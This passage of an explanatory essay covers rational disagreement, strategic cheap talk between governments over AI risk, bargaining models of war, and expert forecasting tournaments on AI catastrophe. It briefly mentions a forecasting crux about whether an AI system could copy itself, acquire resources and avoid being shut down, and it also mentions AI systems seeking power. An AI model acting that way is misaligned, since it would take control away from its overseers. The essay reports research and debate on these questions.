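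Hanson does not prove that these disagreements are irrational. Nobody could calculate m exactly for a real dossier, and he allows that different methods of calculation may suit different people. Still, Eva and Felix would probably gain more from comparing how they got from the dossier to their figures than from looking for more facts about the project. They could also check their past estimates. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing about m that way, but Eva and Felix could, just as someone who cannot calculate π can estimate it by measuring coins.

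### Whether disagreement is honest

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) argued that most disagreements are dishonest. By this they meant that the disagreements arise mainly because people break the standards of rationality they apply to others, not that people lie about their opinions.

Most people believe what they say when they disagree, and academics who accept Aumann's theorem still disagree, even with each other. Neither lying nor ignorance of the theorem explains this, which leaves different priors. Cowen and Hanson doubt that people inherit a separate opinion on every subject they later argue about, because human DNA can't hold that many. But people could inherit a general belief that they reason better than others. Mood, or the way someone first hears about a topic, would then push opinions in random directions, and each person would trust her own.

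Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Yet people readily criticise such self-favouring beliefs in others, as when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson infer that people break the standard they apply to others and deceive themselves about doing so.

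Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare it is to be free of this fault. If one academic in 10,000 were free of it, and each of two million academics had 1,000 long conversations, about ten pairs should no longer disagree on matters where self-favouring opinions are relevant. They know of no such pairs, except perhaps among cult members and devoted fans. This is weak evidence, because ten pairs among two million people would be easy to miss. The surveys of how people rate their own ability also do not show that these ratings cause disputes about other facts.

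A critic might reply that people's priors and ways of thinking differ at random, and that nobody yet knows how to find and remove all these differences. Two people could then sincerely report their best estimates, admit that either might be wrong, and still disagree. Cowen and Hanson answer part of this objection by arguing that someone who does not know which way of thinking is most reliable should average over several, and that another person's opinion is an easy way to sample one.

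They also concede that their charge does not apply to someone who considers self-favouring priors rational and stops criticising others for having them. Such priors may even be useful, because an over-optimistic scientist may work harder and discover more.

One remedy they consider is to disagree only with people who show more signs of self-deception than oneself, such as self-interest or an unwillingness to hear contrary arguments. They warn that a self-deceiver could emphasise whichever signs counted against her opponent.

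Cowen and Hanson's argument applies even to organisations in which some people are irrational. They imagine a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive, who treats subordinates' reports as data and tries to correct for their biases. Two companies run this way should not knowingly disagree. By analogy, governments A and B could converge despite fallible analysts, but only if their leaders were as willing to suspect their own analysts as the other side's.

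### Epistemic peers

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed and equally able to assess the evidence. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and each work out the share in their head. If one gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past, neither seems entitled to remain confident in their answer.

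Christensen and Adam Elga hold that peers should move their estimates towards each other. According to Elga, Eva should ask what chance she would have given herself, before reading the dossier, of being the one who was right if she and Felix disagreed. If Felix is her peer, the answer is 50%. Elga argues that if Eva could favour herself, she could go through a long series of disagreements with Felix, decide that she had been right in most of them, and conclude that she was the better analyst without ever checking the answers.

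Suppose that either 40% or 5% is the correct reading of the dossier, and Eva gives herself a probability w of having read it correctly. Her new estimate should be:

w × 40% + (1 − w) × 5%

Felix can do the same calculation with his own figure. If both have the same confidence in themselves, they get:

| Confidence in own reading | Eva's new estimate | Felix's new estimate | Gap in percentage points |
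|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 26% | 19% | 7 |
| 75% | 31.25% | 13.75% | 17.5 |
| 90% | 36.5% | 8.5% | 28 |

In the first row, each reasoner grants that the other is a peer. In the last row, they have heard each other out and still keep most of their original disagreement.

If one of them were more able than the other, they would still reach the same estimate as long as they agreed about the difference. If both thought Eva was 70% likely to be the one who was right, both would move to 29.5%. Cowen and Hanson make the same point with two witnesses, Mary and John, who see a car speed away. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, John, like Mary, should give her observation more weight than his own.

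Peers must also agree on how to calculate the middle. Averaging Eva's 40% and Felix's 5% gives 22.5%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds (2/3 and 1/19) gives about 0.187, or a probability of 15.8%. Averaging the probabilities makes sense if exactly one of the two readings is correct, as the table assumes, but Eva and Felix might both be partly wrong.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference neglects the evidence in the dossier. Suppose that evidence supports Felix's estimate of 5%, and Eva reached 40% because she counted one incident twice. If both move to 22.5%, then on the equal weight view they are equally reasonable, although nothing in the dossier supports that figure. Kelly argued that Felix may stay at 5%, because Eva's mistake does not change what the evidence supports. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is also evidence, but only alongside the original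 evidence.

But Eva also thinks she read the dossier correctly, so she will believe that Kelly's permission to stand firm applies to her. An outsider who already knows what the dossier supports could use Kelly's view to judge the two analysts, but it is less useful to the analysts themselves. A defender of Kelly could answer that Eva can also misapply Elga's rule, by wrongly deciding that Felix is not her peer.

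That decision is hard to make fairly. Eva should not dismiss Felix just because he said 5%, since that would assume she is right about the disputed question. With a restaurant bill, she could look at how often each of them had been right before. But a dispute about AI may involve many connected questions, such as whether laboratories report their accidents and whether older technologies are a good guide. If Eva thinks Felix is wrong about most of these, Elga accepts that she need not regard him as a peer. This makes his view more realistic, but it also means that the people who disagree most deeply are required to revise their estimates least. Governments A and B might each grant that the other's analysts are intelligent and well informed, and still not count them as peers on catastrophic risk.

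### Words with more than one meaning

Eva and Felix may not have made any mistake if they understood the dossier's wording differently. *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) shows how people with a common prior can reach different estimates from the same information when they interpret its wording differently.

In a simplified version of their example, a car's colour is equally likely to be 400, 403 or 405 on a colour scale. Ann calls colours between 399 and 404 burgundy, while Bob uses the word for colours between 401 and 406. The car is 403, and both of them register only that it is burgundy. Ann concludes that it is 400 or 403, and Bob that it is 403 or 405. Ann is therefore certain that the number is below 404, while Bob gives this a probability of 1/2.

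Ann and Bob could resolve this by exchanging estimates, provided each knows how the other uses the word. Bob could infer from Ann's certainty that the colour is not 405, because she would not have called that burgundy. Halpern and Kets prove that when two people receive the same signal, their estimates match on every question if and only if it is common p-belief, with p = 1, that both received it.

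They also describe a disagreement that exchanging estimates would not resolve. Suppose someone announces publicly that the car is burgundy, and Ann and Bob each take the announcement to be true in their own sense of the word. Ann is again certain and Bob again says 1/2, but her certainty now comes only from how she interprets the announcement, so it gives him no new evidence. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because Ann and Bob had a common prior about the car's colour but not about which colours the announcer would call burgundy.

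The dossier's author might have called a laboratory's safeguards "adequate". Eva could take this to mean the safeguards meet the legal minimum, and Felix that they would stop most accidents. Eva and Felix could settle this part of their disagreement by asking the author, which is much easier than settling a difference in priors.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Halpern and Kets use "ambiguity" to mean that people interpret words differently. Decision theorists use it for cases in which a person cannot assign an event a precise probability and might give a range instead.

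Suppose government A replaces its 20% with a range of 1–30%, and government B replaces its 0.1% with 0.1–5%. The midpoints, 15.5% and 2.55%, differ by a factor of about six, but the ranges overlap from 1% to 5%. Cowen and Hanson cite the philosopher Isaac Levi for the idea that people who hold sets of probabilities agree to disagree when they are mutually aware that their sets do not overlap. A and B would not be disagreeing in this sense.

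A bet would not reveal a disagreement either. If A and B were offered a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, and each would trade only at a price that looked fair on every probability in their own range, A would pay at most $1 and B would not sell for less than $5, so they would not trade. If they used the midpoints of their ranges instead, both would gladly trade at $10.

Lohn (2026) recommends a related approach in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Her *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because she knows of only one star. The *Plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. If she had to give one probability, she might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides she has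 seen.

Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much they do not know. The three answers add up to 100%. Belief is the first answer, and Plausibility is everything except the second. To get a single probability, he divides the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. He uses this to show how two groups of forecasters, at 25% and 0.1%, could have the same Belief:

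| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

In this case, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they did not know. Lohn chose these figures to show what is mathematically possible, but he thinks the groups' Beliefs probably did differ. The concerned group pointed to cases where a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

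The table also shows that a single probability may rest on very little evidence. If the concerned group's evidence against a catastrophe rose from 0.15% to 0.45%, its probability of a catastrophe would fall from 25% to 10%, although the group would still be ignorant of almost everything relevant.

Combining experts' answers can also produce widely varying results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign their remaining certainty to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign it to no catastrophe occurring, the combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, and that analysts have more practice estimating probabilities than estimating either of these.

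Replacing numbers with ranges makes agreement easier to reach but less informative. If A widened its range to 0–100%, the range would overlap with every possible estimate, and B would learn nothing from it. A's record would also be hard to check, because a range that wide can never be wrong. A range also doesn't imply a particular number. If the ends of A's and B's ranges were Beliefs and Plausibilities, Lohn's formula would give probabilities of about 1.4% and 0.1%, far below the midpoints of the ranges.

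New evidence can also widen a range. If both governments see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 and apply it to each end of their ranges, A moves to 9–81% and B to 1–34%. The ranges still overlap, but A is now less certain how large the danger is.

Governments must eventually decide what to do, and overlapping ranges may not help them. Suppose a joint safety measure is worth adopting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. With their original ranges, B would reject the measure, while A could not decide. Both accept that the chance might be between 1% and 5%, too low to justify the measure, but A also accepts that it might be 30%.

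## When a rival has reason to misstate its estimate

Ann and Bob could learn from each other's announcements because each assumed the other was being honest. Governments cannot always assume this. If A wants B to slow down its AI programme, A would like B to think the danger is high, whatever A's own estimate is.

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. If A announces "20%" without showing evidence, that is cheap talk, and how much B should learn from it depends on what A wants.

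### How much cheap talk can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that if the two want somewhat different things, the receiver can learn from the message only which range the truth lies in.

For example, suppose A knows how dangerous a new AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100, and B initially thinks every level is equally likely. B wants to choose a level of precaution equal to the danger, while A wants B to choose one 10 points higher. If B believed A's exact figures, A would add 10 to each. If B learned to subtract 10, A would add 20.

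A can still convey some information by saying only "low" for dangers below 30 and "high" for dangers above 30. B responds to "low" with a precaution level of 15 and to "high" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the danger is 30, A wants a level of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the danger is lower, A prefers 15, and if it is higher, A prefers 65, so A never gains by lying.

If A wanted only 2 extra points of precaution, it could use as many as five ranges, but if it wanted 25 or more, no set of ranges would work and B would learn nothing. More generally, Crawford and Sobel showed that under certain assumptions, messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, people with identical interests can tell each other everything, but if one gains exactly what the other loses, the receiver might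 as well ignore the messages. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested this in a laboratory and found that participants' messages became less informative as their preferences diverged.

### A warning that might be false

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A holds alarming evidence about AI, such as the results of a secret safety test. If A has such evidence, it always says "high risk". Because A wants B to slow down, it also says "high risk" with probability m when it has no such evidence. On hearing the warning, B should calculate:

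probability that the evidence exists = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × m)

| m | B's belief after hearing "high risk" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 30% |

If A never gives a false warning, B can be certain after a warning that the evidence exists. But if A always says "high risk", B's belief stays at 30%. Aumann's theorem allows this because A's estimate is not common knowledge.

B also has to guess m, and A can't help by promising to be honest, because that promise is cheap talk too. So a rival's suspicion can hurt even an honest government. If B thinks A would give a false warning half the time, B will reach only 46%, even if A would never give one.

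A might instead want to understate the danger, perhaps to avoid inspections or to protect investment in its own laboratories. Suppose it says "low risk" every time it has no alarming evidence, and half the time when it does. Hearing "low risk" then lowers B's belief only from 30% to about 18%. A warning would be completely convincing, because A would have no reason to invent one. But B may not know which motive A has. If B thinks the two motives are equally likely, and that A always says whatever suits its motive, neither statement gives B any information about the danger.

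A could avoid this problem by showing B the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with information that a party can withhold but cannot fake. If B can check A's test records for itself, it doesn't matter how often A would have lied. If A wants B to slow down but shows no evidence, B has some reason to think A has none. But A might instead be protecting a secret source or hiding how advanced its own systems are.

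### Conflicting estimates of strength

Political scientists have debated a similar problem in explaining why countries go to war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries cannot settle a crisis because they disagree about their relative power.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 1, such as a territory. A thinks it would win a war with a probability of 0.7, and B thinks it would win with a probability of 0.6. War would cost each of them 0.1. The least that each would accept without fighting is:

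A's minimum = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

B's minimum = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

The two minimums add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize would satisfy both. If they agreed that A's chance was 0.7 and B's was 0.3, the minimums would add up to 0.8. Both would then prefer a settlement to war if it gave A between 0.6 and 0.8 of the prize.

*Mutual optimism* is the condition in which two opponents' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 qualify, even though the second opponent expects to lose. With these costs, a settlement is still possible unless the estimates add up to more than 1.2.

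In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would prefer to fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach one. He thought there were essentially two reasons. The first is that states have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent both. If A had a secret weapon and B had a secret ally, they could correct their estimates by telling each other. But a country that seems strong can demand better terms, so even a weak country has a reason to claim to be strong. The second reason is that states may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers this the more serious of the two problems in a race to build advanced AI.

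### What willingness to fight reveals

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational countries. They begin with a dice game. Ann and Bob each roll a die in private, then say at the same time whether they want to play. If both say yes, whoever rolled the higher number wins $1 from the other, and each also pays a ten-cent fee.

If Ann considers only her own die, she will want to play with a 4, a 5 or a 6. With a 4, for example, she would beat three of Bob's possible numbers and lose to two. But if Bob also plays only with a 4 or higher, Ann cannot win with a 4, so she should refuse. Bob should refuse with a 4 for the same reason. A 5 can then only tie or lose, so they should both refuse with a 5 as well. That leaves only a 6, and if both have a 6, they tie and still pay the fee, so Ann and Bob never play.

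Fey and Ramsay proved a general version of this result for two countries with a common prior. Their proof assumes that war is costly and happens only if both countries choose to stand firm. If either chooses to negotiate, they reach a settlement, whose terms may depend on the true balance of power but not on which country asked to negotiate. The proof also assumes that when the countries are about to fight, this is common knowledge.

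The proof uses the same averaging step as Aumann's. Consider all the states in which war occurs. Each country fights only when it expects to do at least as well as it would from the settlement, so this must also be true on average across those states. Adding the two countries' expectations together gives:

A's chance + B's chance − total costs ≥ A's share + B's share

The chances and the shares each add up to 1, so this requires 1 minus the costs of war to be at least 1, which is impossible. As in the no-trade theorem, each side's willingness to go ahead should make the other reconsider. If A sees that B is ready to fight, A should suspect that its own estimate of 0.7 is too high.

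The result also holds for some leaders who process information badly, such as those who ignore bad news, provided they never rule out the true state and the sets of states they consider possible are either separate or fit one inside another. If the sets partly overlap, optimism can persist. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, a country would win in the second of three states and lose in the other two. In the first state, its leader thinks only the first two are possible, and in the third, only the last two. In the second state, the leader is certain of victory. The leader therefore always puts the chance of winning at 60% or more, although the average chance across the three states is only 43%. The rival cannot tell the three states apart and correctly gives itself a 57% chance. If the losses from war would be small enough, both may prefer to fight.

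### If the countries have different priors

Fey and Ramsay's proof also needs a common prior. The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam had already published a model in 2004 in which two countries have different priors about which would win a fight to the finish. Fey and Ramsay objected that this departure from the usual assumption was unnecessary. Smith and Stam defended the departure in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006) as a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle a difference in beliefs through war.

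If A's 0.7 and B's 0.6 come from different priors and neither has any private information, B's willingness to fight gives A no reason to reconsider. The fighting itself might give A a reason, because both countries can see who is winning. Suppose A loses the early battles, and both agree that these defeats are six times as likely if A is going to lose the war. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate of its own chance falls from 70% to 28%, while B's estimate of its own chance rises from 60% to 90%. If further fighting would still cost each side 0.1, their minimum demands are now 0.18 and 0.8, which leaves just enough room for a settlement even though they still disagree about the odds.

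In their 2007 paper, Fey and Ramsay accepted that different priors could lead to war. They showed that any finite model with different priors can be rewritten as one in which the countries share a prior but process information badly, and vice versa. They preferred the second description because it offers some explanation of why the countries disagree, but they called the choice largely a matter of taste. The mathematics therefore cannot show whether two rival governments started from different assumptions or made mistakes with the same ones.

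### Whether one side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, rejected two of Fey and Ramsay's other assumptions: that either country can impose a settlement on an opponent who would rather fight, and that its terms do not depend on how the countries behave during the crisis.

To show what is wrong with the first assumption, they describe two countries with equal chances of winning a war that would cost each of them 1/4 of the prize. War is therefore worth 1/4 to each, and both know this. Suppose a settlement would give the first country 4/5 of the prize and the second 1/5. The second would do better by fighting, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the first can choose to negotiate, and the second then has to accept its 1/5. The model's rules produce this peace, whatever the countries know about each other.

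Slantchev and Tarar prefer a standard model in which one country makes a single offer and the other either accepts it or fights. The numbers here give the same estimates as the earlier example, and each side again loses 0.1 in a war. B holds the whole prize, and A wants a share. A knows whether it is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is strong, so B puts its own chance of winning at 0.6. A weak A would accept 0.2 of the prize, but a strong A would insist on 0.6.

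| B's offer | If A is weak (75%) | If A is strong (25%) | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A accepts, B keeps 0.8 | War, worth 0.2 to B | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | A accepts, B keeps 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.4 | 0.40 |

B could guarantee peace by offering 0.6, but it expects to do better by offering 0.2 and taking a 25% risk of war. If A is strong, they fight. Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic when it thinks a strong A is unlikely enough to make the low offer worthwhile, and they call A optimistic when it is strong. By these definitions, war occurs in their model exactly when both sides are optimistic.

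Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this argument. When A refuses the offer of 0.2, B learns that A is strong. Their estimates are then 0.7 and 0.3, and B would rather offer 0.6 than fight. Fey and Ramsay argued that if the two countries had a hot line, one of them would use it. On this view, war happens only because B can't make a second offer in the model.

Slantchev and Tarar gave two answers. First, if A had more than two possible levels of strength, B might still be optimistic after the first refusal, having learned only that A was not at the weakest level. B might then make another low offer that a very strong A would also refuse. Second, if B could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything. In the example, B could keep the whole prize by continuing to talk, even though A would rather fight than go on receiving nothing. So A's threat to fight can win concessions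 only if A can end the talks at some point.

They also argued that the dice game is a poor guide to a crisis because a crisis is too different from trade. A trader with good private information wants to hide it so that others will accept the deal, and a trader with bad information has no reason to pretend to want a deal. In a crisis, a strong country wants its rival to know that it is strong, but a weak country can gain by bluffing. So if B sees A preparing to fight, B cannot tell whether A is confident or hoping to frighten B into a concession.

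Such a signal is credible only if a weak country would be reluctant to send it, usually because sending it creates a real risk of war. Warnings about AI can become more credible in a similar way. If A stopped its own most advanced project while urging B to slow down, it would be making a sacrifice that a government without alarming evidence would be less willing to make. B could then reasonably assume a lower value of m.

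### Optimism without war, and war without optimism

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) dropped the assumption that war requires both sides' consent. They still found no close link between mutual optimism and war.

In one of their examples, two countries are at peace and each gets half the prize, but either can start a war. Each country is equally likely to be one of three kinds. An attacker has a new weapon, such as poison gas, a defender has protection against it, and an unprepared country has neither. An attacker beats an unprepared country 90% of the time, but a defender beats an attacker 70% of the time. In any other war, each side has a 50% chance of winning. Attackers and defenders therefore each have about a 57% chance of winning against an opponent whose kind they don't know. If each country loses the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting, attackers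 and defenders both expect slightly more from war than from peace.

Yet in the unique equilibrium, only attackers start wars. A defender knows that an attacker will fight anyway, so its decision matters only against another defender or an unprepared country, and it has just an even chance of beating either. Two defenders therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic. War does break out between an attacker and an unprepared country, although only the attacker is optimistic.

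In another of their examples, war can break out even though nobody is optimistic. Each country has a one in three chance of being vulnerable. Sound countries beat vulnerable ones 65% of the time, and countries of the same type are evenly matched, so a sound country has a 55% chance against an unknown opponent. If war costs 0.1, it would do better to keep its half of the prize than to fight such an opponent. But if every sound country expects other sound countries to attack, its own decision matters only against a vulnerable opponent, since a sound one would attack anyway. Attacking a vulnerable opponent is worthwhile, so sound countries attack, and war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. The same game has another equilibrium in which nobody attacks, so war depends on what each country expects the other to do.

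Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, replied to Slantchev and Tarar that only B is uncertain in the standard model. A knows its true chance of winning, so they did not think it made sense to call A optimistic. They also considered the definition of B's optimism circular, because it applies exactly when B makes an offer that risks war. Once B is making the low offer, more optimism makes war less likely. If B's estimate of the chance that A is strong fell from 25% to 5%, the risk of war would also fall from 25% to 5%.

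Fey and Ramsay then studied bargaining in which both countries have private information about their strength. They found that mutual optimism, under several definitions, was never both necessary and sufficient for war. A country that makes an offer can signal its strength by demanding more, and slightly weaker countries have a reason to copy it. Some of these demands lead to war, even if the country making them is almost certain to lose. In the equilibria they considered, there was always some risk of war unless even the strongest possible opponent would rather give up the whole prize than fight.

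The two sides agree that private information can lead to war, and that conflicting estimates alone do not explain how. They disagree about whether the standard model shows mutual optimism causing war, and the answer depends largely on how they define optimism. They also disagree about whether a country that wants to avoid war can do so without offering its rival enough to make peace worthwhile. Whether opposing leaders share a prior also remains open.

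History may not settle these questions easily. Fey and Ramsay ask whether Germany went to war in 1914 because its leaders were optimistic, or because, as the German general Moltke wrote, they expected to be in a worse position if they waited. The second explanation is a commitment problem, because Russia could not credibly promise not to use its growing strength later. Even if the two governments had exchanged honest estimates and agreed on how strong each would become, Germany would still have had a reason to fight before Russia grew stronger.

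## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe after long debate

Governments have reasons to mislead each other, so their failure to agree may show only that neither believes the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's studies come closer to testing honest disagreement, because the participants were not competing for territory and could share their reasons as well as their estimates. Months of discussion still hardly changed their views on AI.

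### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The introduction to Hadshar's post gives these two numbers the other way round, but the post's table of results has 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI. About 30 AI experts answered the same questions.

Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions about years after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest predictions scored highest.

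The median estimates were:

| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants thought an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people in very remote places. Others replied that there were many ways to cause extinction and that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

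The AI experts and superforecasters seem to have disagreed mostly about what would happen once advanced AI existed, rather than how soon it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The medians were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Without that assumption, survey participants had given medians of 2% and 0.225%. Assuming AGI reduced the ratio between the groups only from about nine to six, though just 23 experts answered the question that assumed it.

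The people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates than the rest. In the top fifth of each group, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among AI experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. This is weak evidence that better judges see less danger, because the top fifth of the experts was only five people. The superforecasters also owed their higher scores to predicting each other well, which may have been easy because they are a small community that often discusses forecasts.

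Participants disagreed much less about what to do. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in a question asked after the tournament, about how to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Their answers are consistent if they thought AI was less dangerous than nuclear war but more neglected.

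### Eight weeks on one question

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside many other topics was too little time to absorb them. The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, addressed this objection through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 22 people discussed mainly whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

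Everyone was estimating the same thing, because the organisers defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Eleven participants, all domain experts, were "concerned" about AI. They came to the study through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

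The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end of the debate, the two groups' odds still differed by a factor of about 200.

Even this small convergence was partly due to events outside the study. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three were responding to good news that was available to everyone rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

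Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups had not misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the study was less sure. The concerned group began its summary of its own position by claiming that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics' summary of that position omitted this claim, so the sceptics may have missed an important reason for starting from a high estimate.

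### Scoring the cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. The participants looked for cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030, so that people could learn something well before 2100. The organisers then scored each question in two ways.

The first score, *value of information*, measures how much a person should expect the answer to change her own belief. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples:

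| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

For the concerned participant, the event would be good news, such as a breakthrough in making AI safe, and for the sceptic it would be bad news.

The organisers compared each question with an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. They rate questions like these as 5–10% as informative as the oracle. Measured by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain, learning the answer to such a question would remove on average about 5% of the concerned participant's uncertainty and about 9% of the sceptic's. At least half of the people in each group had a question this good or better.

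The second score, *value of discrimination*, measures how much two people should expect the answer to a question to change the gap between their forecasts. The question is a *convergent crux* if they should expect the gap to narrow and a *divergent crux* if they should expect it to widen.

One of the best convergent cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

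The Forecasting Research Institute thinks a single question could hardly narrow a disagreement much more. If two people who disagree widely both thought one answer would probably bring them together, they would already disagree less.

A made-up example shows what limits the score. Greta puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Hugo puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. Both think there is a 50% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous capability. If evaluators find it, Greta would move to 30% and Hugo to 1.9%, a gap of 28.1 points. If they don't, Greta would move to 10% and Hugo to 0.1%, a gap of 9.9 points. These two gaps average 19 points. Whenever two people agree on how likely each answer is, the difference between their estimates must average out to its present size, because each person's possible later estimates must average out to the present one.

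Now suppose Hugo thinks there is only a 10% chance of the finding, and would move his estimate to 8.2% if it came and 0.2% if it did not. The gap between his estimate and Greta's would be 21.8 points with the finding and 9.8 without it. Greta still thinks both outcomes are equally likely, so she expects a gap of 15.8 points, while Hugo expects one of 11. Both now expect to end up closer, because at least one of them is likely to be surprised.

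So people can expect the answer to a question to bring their forecasts closer only if they disagree about what that answer will be. Good cruxes are therefore hard to find among people with similar views of the near future, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term developments in AI. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress turned out to be weak cruxes, although people often discuss them.

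The two groups also tended to find different questions informative. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The METR question was unusual because it mattered to both groups. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, and concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one.

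Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. The organisers think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that she has learned something. Aumann's theorem relies on the same inference, but it requires people to make it about their opponents too. These participants could see their opponents' estimates for eight weeks and barely changed their own.

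### Agreement over a thousand years

The gap was much smaller when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Participants estimated the chance that, within the next 1,000 years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or bring average well-being below 4 out of 10. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group therefore placed most of the danger before 2100, and the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

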